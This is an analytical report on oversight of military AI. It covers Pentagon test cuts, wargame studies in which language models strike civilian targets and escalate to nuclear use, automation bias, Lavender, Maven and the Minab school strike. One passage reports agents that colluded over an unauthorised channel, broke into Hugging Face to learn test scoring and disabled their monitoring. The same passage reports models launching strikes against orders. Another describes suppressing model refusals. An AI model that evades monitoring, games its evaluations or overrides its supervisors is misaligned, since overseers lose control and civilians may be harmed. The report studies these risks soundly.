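The office of the director of operational test and evaluation provides an additional safeguard for weapons by overseeing realistic trials before the forces rely on a new system. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated the changes would save $300 million a year.

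CBS News reported that the office was evaluating more than 230 weapon systems at the time, so the staff cut raised the load from about two and a half systems per person to five. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research contractor that supported the office, also decided to shrink its workforce. Reports of the budget cut differ. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a June 2025 USNI News article that put it at 80%, whereas Liang's 2026 report on the Senate's defense bill described a proposed cut of two-thirds. The figures may refer to different budget years.

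GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a letter and briefing dated 30 June, reviewed the reorganisation at Congress's request. It found that the staff cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). This is evidence of less scrutiny, but it doesn't show that a faulty weapon has reached the troops. Evidence of that might take years to appear, and fewer people are now available to look for it.

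Hegseth's complaint about slowness has some support. Weapons programmes told GAO that problems discovered in testing had contributed to delays. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) proposed involving testers from the start, testing repeatedly during development and continuing to collect feedback from users, which would probably take more of the testers' time. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the other, which would have required testers to set out how they would get continuing feedback from users. That recommendation may be the most useful of the 13 for general-purpose AI, since users are the first to learn what a model actually does for them.

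The services also disagree about how much testing is enough. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, found that each service sets its own evidence thresholds for AI, including sample sizes and the kinds of adversarial attack a model must withstand. The Navy does not have to read the Air Force's results for a similar model. He also found that the services routinely take three to six months to authorise software for their networks, while Hegseth's target for new models is 30 days. A common standard would let one service reuse another's tests and save some of that time without making the tests less rigorous.

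### The record of senior reviews

One simple measure of Directive 3000.09 is how many autonomous weapons have gone through its senior review. In 2019, almost seven years after the Pentagon issued the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. The department was less open by January 2023. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* reports that when campaigners against such weapons asked how often officials had used the process, the department replied that it could not comment on specific weapons, although its 2019 answer had not named any.

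A count of zero reviews is hard to interpret. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. The services might also have avoided designs that would need review, in which case the directive was restraining them even though no reviews took place. Or the most autonomous systems might still have been experiments, which need no review. In early 2023 these included the Air Force's planned drone wingmen and the Navy's unmanned ships.

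The exemptions could also keep the number of senior reviews low. The 2023 text exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend unmanned vehicles by attacking equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, gave Breaking Defense the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with a gun to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire on them, and its makers would not have needed a senior review, even though tanks usually have people inside.

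The 2019 statement predates the military's use of large language models, so it is not evidence of how officials would treat a drone that runs one. Congress should now at least hear of any waivers. An auditor with the right clearance would have to read the department's written decisions on exemptions to learn why a weapon had neither a review nor a waiver.

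## Tests of models and of the people who supervise them

Auditors can find out whether a project has a monitoring plan, but not what its model would recommend in a war. Researchers can test that by putting a model in a simulated conflict and recording its choices. They can also give people bad advice from a machine and count how many follow it. Both kinds of experiment help assess whether existing rules are enough, because those rules rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes.

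### A simulated war between six countries

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in charge of six fictional countries. In each run, a single model played all six. The war begins when Oceana launches a surprise air and missile attack on its neighbour Eastland. Over 14 days, the model picks up to three actions a day for each country from a list of 30, and another model summarises the consequences for the next day.

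Half of the 30 actions are strikes. Five are on military targets such as airbases, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as power stations and railway hubs, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The list describes the civilian targets plainly, so a model that chose to bomb a hospital had not mistaken it for something else.

Drinkall ran each model 30 times, ten times each with the war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Two of the four measures are the average numbers of civilian and dual-use strikes per run. For the other two, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty score based on three of the deadliest comparable attacks of the past decade. A bridge scores 5 and a hospital 210. One measure averages the scores of all strikes on these targets, and the other averages the highest score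 in each run.

| Model | Civilian strikes per run (95% confidence interval) | Runs with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | about two-thirds | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | about a third | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | about a sixth | 14.8 |

All three models attacked civilian targets, which breaks the rule of distinction. Llama did so almost four times as often as Gemini, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4o's average was not clearly different from either, but GPT-4o was significantly less likely than Llama to attack any civilian target at all. Llama also had the highest casualty scores. The dual-use figures are similar across the models and do not show breaches of the law, since a dual-use target such as a power station can be lawful to attack.

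The share of days on which at least one country struck a civilian target rose from 2.5% in the first four days of the war to 25% in the last five. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 to 27.7 over the same period. A test that stopped after a few exchanges would have missed most of these attacks.

The setting mattered much less than the model. Drinkall found no significant regional difference in civilian strikes, but Gemini chose 1.8 times as many dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. With only ten runs per region, smaller biases would be hard to detect.

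These results are better evidence of what the models can do than of how often they would do it. Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days can take up to 252 actions, so even Llama chose civilian targets for only about 1.4% of the possible total. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and the prompts never mention the law. The study also had no human comparison group. The casualty scores are rough, and the paper's two lists of civilian targets are inconsistent, with a commercial airport in one where the other has a school.

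### Questions about the law and requests to break it

A lack of legal knowledge probably does not explain GPT-4o's attacks on civilian targets. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o tied for the top score of 95.4%, and the weakest model scored 81.1%.

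Some of the questions look easy. One asks about an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. The right answer is the textbook rule of proportionality, and the two wrong ones are that no civilian death is ever acceptable and that civilian deaths do not matter. Another question is about generals' financial disclosure forms. A high score shows that a model can recognise a rule when asked for it, which is much easier than applying the rule to a messy report.

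GPT-4o also refuses openly unlawful orders. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) asked eight models to help violate the law of armed conflict. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the test used 322 prompts, including requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and GPT-4o was one of three that refused more than 98%.

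Yet a model of the same name attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's wars. The most likely explanation is the difference in the tasks. Mavi and colleagues asked for something obviously illegal, while Drinkall described a war and asked the model to choose from a list of options. A headquarters is more likely to ask "What should we strike next?" than to ask for a war crime, so Drinkall's test is closer to how the military would use a model. Legal quizzes and refusal tests can identify a bad model, but passing them is weak evidence that a model will choose lawful targets.

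Refusals also hinder lawful work. Johns and colleagues found that two models refused some questions about when soldiers may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage". In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that military models should never refuse, because soldiers in danger need answers quickly. To suppress refusals, they altered a model already adapted for military use. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by 2% on average.

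FitzGerald and colleagues focused on legitimate questions, but a technique that suppresses refusals in general would probably suppress refusals of unlawful orders too. An armed force that can modify a model could therefore remove this safeguard without making the model much less useful. The results of Mavi and colleagues may not apply to a model modified in this way.

### Plans for battles taken from history

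A more demanding test is to have a model write a plan and then check whether the plan is lawful. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, disguised the names and places, and asked nine models what to do. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models marked the answers against them. A model's compliance score is the share of the scenarios' legal constraints that its plans met.

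| Model | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. Models that named more of the relevant legal constraints also broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues think most violations came from overlooking a constraint. Switching on a model's built-in reasoning mode, in which it works through the problem before answering, raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues also suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. This would be easy to do, but their experiment did not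 test it.

The small models matter because they can run on a laptop or in a vehicle without a connection to a data centre. Engineers often compress such models further by storing their numbers less precisely. The heaviest compression in the test cut the compliance of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 31% to 7.5%. A legal review of the full model would therefore be a poor guide to the compressed copy, even though both have the same name and training.

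The commercial models' refusals had little to do with whether an operation was legal. All three models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, though the violence and legal dilemmas were similar. A commander therefore could not treat the lack of a refusal as a sign that the operation had passed a legal check.

Contradictory intelligence harmed the plans more than missing intelligence did. Li and colleagues also scored the military quality of each plan from 0 to 1. Claude's average fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when they removed 40% of the information, but to 0.48 when they replaced the same share with contradictory reports. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other. This is a legal problem as well as a military one, because a commander who isn't told about the contradiction has no reason to doubt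 the target.

The marking is the weakest part of the study. Two of the three judges were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which also took first and second place. Human experts also marked 27 of the scenarios. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro each agreed with the experts on 25 of them, and the third judge, DeepSeek, agreed on 23. Errors of that size could explain the 3.5-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro, but not the gap of over 35 points between the large models and the small ones.

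### How a deadline changed behaviour in nuclear crises

Drinkall's simulation adapts a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models each ran eight fictional countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes to nuclear war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that their decisions followed no predictable pattern. Another 2024 study found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

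Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a similar test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

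A tester who ran only open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 cautious. In those games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. When games had a fixed end, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches.

Each model played only 14 sides in these games, counting both sides when it played itself. Payne also notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, the result is a good reason to test targeting tools with and without time pressure. A model that makes restrained recommendations in an unhurried trial could recommend something much more violent when an officer types that the target will leave in ten minutes.

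### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

The usual answer to all these failures is that a person makes the final decision. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and his co-author tested how people treat a machine's advice. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

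After five practice rounds, participants did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether it was right. Some rounds had no advice, for comparison.

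People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in the technology changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If so, the Pentagon may be creating many overconfident users by giving chatbots to its whole workforce.

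The study is better evidence about who relies on AI than about who relies on it too much, because changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would have got them 2.5. Someone who does little better than chance may be wise to listen to an adviser.

A later experiment measured responses to good and bad AI advice separately. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%.

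The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser was well tested, but this information made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response supports the ICRC's advice to share test results with users, since people with some training seem to act on them.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. They were all at an American academy and took the test in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. The statistical analysis controls for practice scores, age and sex, but not for everything that might distinguish a future officer from other students.

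The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Since the advice was correct in only about half the rounds, people must have kept their own answer in roughly nine out of ten of those. Many had probably already answered correctly, so the figure is hard to interpret as a sign of widespread distrust of AI.

In the earlier example, a model flags 68 buildings, 49 of them civilian. As a very rough estimate, an officer who accepted wrong flags at the cadets' rate of 8% would approve attacks on about four civilian buildings, and one who accepted them at the public's rate would approve attacks on about nine. Either result is far better than bombing all 49, so a human check is worth having, but it does not come close to guaranteeing that the targets are lawful.

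The real figure could be higher. Participants had to give an answer before they heard the advice, whereas an officer with a list from Maven sees the model's answer first. Participants could also see the aircraft, while the officer may have only a summary. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors when a machine is almost always right. If that holds for targeting, better models would make fewer mistakes, but their users would miss a larger share of them.

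But an officer planning a strike usually has more than ten seconds and can consult colleagues. A headquarters could also adopt the experiment's better procedure by having officers record their own judgement of a building before the software shows them its rating. This would use up much of the time the software saves, but it might be practical for a random sample of targets.

Military history has examples of both kinds of mistake. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the errors worse. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. Training officers only to distrust the machine would have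 been little help on the *Vincennes*.

### What a test before deployment can promise

Some AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. These cases did not involve weapons, but an agent that tries to learn how it is scored may behave well only when it expects to be scored.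 *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and finds no method yet for verifying that a model will avoid catastrophic escalation.

A model that behaves well in tests may act differently in a real war. Drinkall told the models to treat their decisions "as if they carry real world consequences", but they may still have responded to the scenario as a game. Payne's simulation had winners and losers, which could have encouraged aggression. The human experiments have a similar weakness. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft harmed nobody, and fear or exhaustion might make an officer in combat either more careful or more willing to defer to the machine.

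The wording of a prompt could also change the results a lot. A headquarters would probably give its model the rules of engagement, which Drinkall did not. Repeating the 90 simulations with a paragraph on the law in the prompt would show how much of the problem a simple instruction can solve. Until someone does that, the civilian strikes are better evidence against using a model without legal instructions than against using a model at all.

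The tested models are also out of date. Li and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2026, and Drinkall's models were older. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may follow the law better or fail in new ways. Li and colleagues spent three to five hours checking and annotating each of the 136 scenarios, or roughly 400 to 700 hours in all, but testing a new model takes far less work because the checklists are already written and the marking is automated. An armed force could therefore repeat such a test with every update, even if it replaced its models every month.

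Public tests also leave out the models that armed forces use. A military version may have extra training, classified data and connections to other software, and it may refuse fewer requests. Drinkall suspects, but has not shown, that harmful tendencies would survive retraining, because developers find it hard to remove what a model has learned. Only the Pentagon and its suppliers can check. They could run Li and colleagues' scenarios on the model inside Maven, with Maven's instructions and tools, and have officers review the plans under a realistic deadline.

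## What recent wars show about AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces have used targeting software under real deadlines in Gaza and later in Venezuela and Iran. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and governments have published very little. The best-documented attack is the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, but the Pentagon has not released its inquiry into that strike.

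### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military uses Lavender and Gospel only for targeting, which makes them a good comparison for a general-purpose model like Claude. Lavender rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and Gospel suggests buildings to attack. In November 2023, the military's website described Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly, with an analyst checking each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army's targeting software had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year that the army had found in Gaza before then.

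The best-known figures on Lavender come from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call for an April 2024 article. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected fighters early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one officer could approve the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

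The officers also said that staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. The check on a target's sex would catch only the women among them. The 90% figure also measures how often Lavender correctly identified links to Hamas as the army defined them, so it does not show that 90% of the people marked were lawful targets.

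Two of the officers said that commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior fighter, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The *New York Times* partly confirmed this in December 2024. It reported, from military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The rule of proportionality requires a judgement about each attack, so a standing allowance would be unlawful if officers used it in place of that judgement.

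The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts assessed the expected civilian harm case by case. It later acknowledged to the *New York Times* that it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October. The army's directives could require an independent check of each target without setting a minimum time for it, which makes the denial easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts.

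*Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford policy memo by Solomon, uses Lavender to argue for rules on language models. The comparison is limited because Lavender is not known to contain a language model. Lavender's users also had an accuracy figure, though a flawed one, while nobody has published one for Claude's work in Maven.

### Claude and Maven in Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and press reports later said that they had used Claude in the operation. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives Maduro as an example of the moving targets that military AI mostly helps to find. That example does not establish what Claude did. The model might have translated messages, summarised reports or helped to plan the raid, and these uses raise very different legal questions.

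The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is better documented. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said publicly that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster than the enemy could react. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them.

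Reports differ on Claude's role. Albergotti describes a fairly modest one, in which the model scans and summarises documents and Maven uses the results. NOTUS wrote that Claude "reportedly" helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, and Lyngaas reported that it flagged possible targets. All three could be right, since different staff may have used it differently, and "orchestrate" may mean only that the model ran inside the planners' software. The reporting describes the summarising role most specifically, and an omission from a summary is enough to matter legally.

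*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the joint US-Israeli campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. American forces may not have struck all of them. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because planners had chosen many of the targets well before the war and several teams could work at once.

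Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry told Bloomberg that work on proposed target lists that once took staff hours took minutes with Maven. This is the closest available figure to a review time. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from an openly partisan newsletter, summarises the Bloomberg investigation, which was published in September 2026. The newsletter's headline is stronger than the findings it reports, which list AI as one cause among several.

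| | Lavender in Gaza | Maven in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Reported review time | About 20 seconds per person (one anonymous officer) | Minutes instead of hours to prepare target lists (anonymous officials) |
| Reported error rate | About 10% (anonymous officers) | None published |
| Reported limit on civilian deaths | 15–20 for a junior fighter (anonymous officers) | None published |
| Official answer | It is a database, and analysts check every target | Operators and commanders are responsible |

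The public does not know who approved the targets in Iran, and no official has named the officer who approved the one in Minab. Former military leaders told Albergotti that for fixed sites, Central Command normally keeps a list compiled over decades, military lawyers examine it, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If staff followed that practice, people approved every fixed target at least twice.

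### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. Both girls and boys studied there, the boys on the ground floor, although news reports often call it a girls' school. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016. A *Washington Post* analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Air Force Times noted that the school had its own website.

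American target records did not reflect any of this. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a US official and a second person briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry, who said Central Command had used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Bloomberg's sources, one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the school was on lists of "verified targets" when the war began.

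The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has reconstructed the morning of 28 February from dozens of local sources. When news of the war arrived, staff announced that the school was closing and began to phone parents. Many parents said they had half an hour or less. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11.16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. A doctor quoted in one local report said staff had moved children to the prayer room between the explosions and the second missile hit them there. Moving the children in less than a minute would have been difficult, but both accounts describe two missiles.

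Airwars identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor put the total at 156, including 73 boys and 47 girls. The two lists do not match exactly.

The main independent finding comes from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. In September the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission as saying that the school building was "the intended point of impact". The mission based its report on 73 interviews, satellite images, videos and weapons analysis, and counted seven detonation points across the school and the base.

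That finding rules out a missile that went off course. It also fits the anonymous officials' accounts of old coordinates. This agreement is reassuring because the two kinds of evidence are independent, since the investigators examined the damage from outside and the officials knew the target file. But "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission did not have the American records that would show what the planners believed.

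### Whether AI contributed

Two weeks after the strike, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The department has not answered publicly. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the people who compiled the target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a careful comparison of satellite images would have revealed the school.

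In July CNN reported a different failure. Three anonymous sources said that officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If that is right, the alerts worked and people overrode them.

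Two months later, Bloomberg's sources gave nearly the opposite account, saying that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site and that it had not. The two reports may concern different programs, or CNN's sources may have meant general warnings about old data while Bloomberg's meant an alert on this particular file. The reports could also conflict. Neither group of sources is neutral, since officials can protect themselves by blaming the software, and people close to the software by blaming officials.

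Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It later added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

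AI probably made the error harder to catch rather than creating it. The wrong entry was years old, and someone had probably put the compound on the target list long before the war. Maven then helped staff process so many targets that each got less attention, and some staff took the lack of an alert as a sign that the data were sound. The experiments with cadets did not measure this form of automation bias.

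None of these accounts links Claude to the Minab target file. It may have summarised documents about the compound, or it may have played no part. So the strike is fairly good evidence about the pace of AI-assisted targeting and the checks on it, but poor evidence about how reliable language models are.

### Whether planners did enough to verify the target

No court has applied the Article 57 duty of feasible verification to Minab, so any conclusion has to be inferred from the UN findings and the press reports. If those are broadly accurate, the planners probably failed to meet that duty.

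The school was a fixed building, and the United States chose when to start the war. A reviewer needed to compare a recent satellite image with an older one. If each comparison took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. Central Command draws on the work of thousands of people, so such a check looks feasible even on short notice.

Analysts could have checked the compound at any time in the previous nine years. The department could reply that the order for a large attack came only in the last days of February, and that delaying might have meant giving up surprise. That argument would be reasonable for a missile launcher that had appeared the day before, but it is much weaker for this compound. Planners could also have left the building off the first day's list and checked it afterwards.

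CNN's account, if true, makes the failure worse. According to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*, senior officers received messages that the data "needed to be re-vetted", but targets went onto the strike list anyway. An officer who has read such a message has a specific reason to doubt the target but still does not know that the building is a school, because old data are often correct. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to show that the officer knew the attack would hit civilians, but might be able to show that the officer saw the risk and accepted it.

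Relying on Maven would not be a good defence either. Staff who expected it to detect old data needed a reason to believe it could, such as a test in which it had done so, and there is no public sign that anyone ran one.

### Inquiries, a hearing and few consequences

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, then said he was not certain who was responsible and would accept the Pentagon's findings. The military opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress said that the general had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and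 Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released the findings by late November.

The military came closest to an official admission when it said the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The mission called for compensation and independent investigations, but it cannot bring criminal cases.

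Congress held a hearing on AI and targeting on 16 September 2026, the day before the mission presented its findings and a few days before Bloomberg's report. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning applies directly to the department's usual assurance that humans make the decisions. People approved the target in Minab, and their approval did not protect the school. However, the testimony was expert opinion and did not establish how long anyone spent on a particular target.

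There is no public report that the Pentagon has disciplined anyone over Minab. After a similar mistake in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, discipline took eleven months. Planners had located the wrong building, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA, which had proposed the target, dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The Minab inquiry has not yet taken that long, so discipline could still follow.

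The known changes since the strike are to software. The department has announced no rule on how old target data may be or who must recheck a site before an attack. The pending rewrite of Directive 3000.09 would be an obvious place for such a rule if the new text covered Maven. Civilian-harm specialists might have caught the error, but after Hegseth's staff cuts, none reviewed the site, according to Bloomberg's sources.

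### The argument that AI makes attacks more accurate

The military argues that people with better information make fewer mistakes and that they remain responsible for their decisions. Minab gives the first claim some support. The information that would have saved the school was public, and a program that searched the internet and compared images for every target could have found it, while tired analysts with a thousand files might have missed it. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which cause some terrible accidents but, in his view, far fewer than human drivers do.

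The comparison with safer cars does not account for how often the technology is used. People do not usually drive ten times as far because their car is safer, but a headquarters with faster software may attack many more targets, as Albergotti himself recognises. If AI halved the share of mistaken strikes from 2% to 1% while the number of targets rose from 250 to 1,000, the number of mistaken strikes would double from five to ten.

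Accuracy also depends on what the military asks for. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing tasks can make the same error faster. He said militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so suppliers don't build them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks the software is mainly meant to produce as many targets as possible, and that officers have very little time to review them.

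The department is right that people remain legally responsible. But after nine months, nobody outside the government knows who approved the strike on Minab, and legal responsibility does little to make future officers more careful if nobody can trace it to a person.

### The missing records and the missing comparison

Someone with access to the classified logs could answer most of the open questions. The logs should show when each reviewer opened the Minab file, whether an alert appeared, whether a language model had summarised anything in the file, and how long passed before approval. Without the logs, outsiders depend on sources who choose what to disclose. Under Solomon's proposal, an official would record the prompt, the output and a short justification whenever a military decision relies on a language model, and the military would keep these records for at least five years. The records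 would help a later inquiry, provided someone outside the chain of command could read them.

Even complete logs from one strike would not show whether AI makes attacks safer or more dangerous overall. The Minab strike became widely known because it hit a school full of children. A missile that hit an empty warehouse by mistake would probably attract no attention, so the error rate can't be reliably estimated from the number of known errors. There is also no comparable set of attacks that staff planned without AI. Outdated data led to deaths long before Maven, as in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but a single case is not enough to estimate an error rate without AI.

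To compare them properly, the Pentagon could take random samples of targets prepared with and without Maven and check each target against what was there. It would need about 2,300 targets in each group to distinguish reliably between error rates of 1% and 2%. There were 13,000 targets in the first month in Iran alone. If staff used Maven for nearly all of them, the group prepared without it would have to come from an earlier campaign, and the result would be less certain because the targets and intelligence were different. Lewis's point also applies here: a military cannot know whether its tools are helping if it does not assess the effects of its attacks.

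## The dispute over contract limits on military AI use

A supplier's terms of use, which the government does not write, are a check on military AI. Most AI companies have a usage policy, which lists things customers agree not to do with the model. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, describes such policies as common. Companies wrote them mainly for public use, to rule out things like fraud. When the military began to buy the same models, the policies became part of its contracts and so applied to intelligence work and war.

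Suppliers can also change these rules. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later. Anthropic also loosened its terms for national security work. By January 2026, those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

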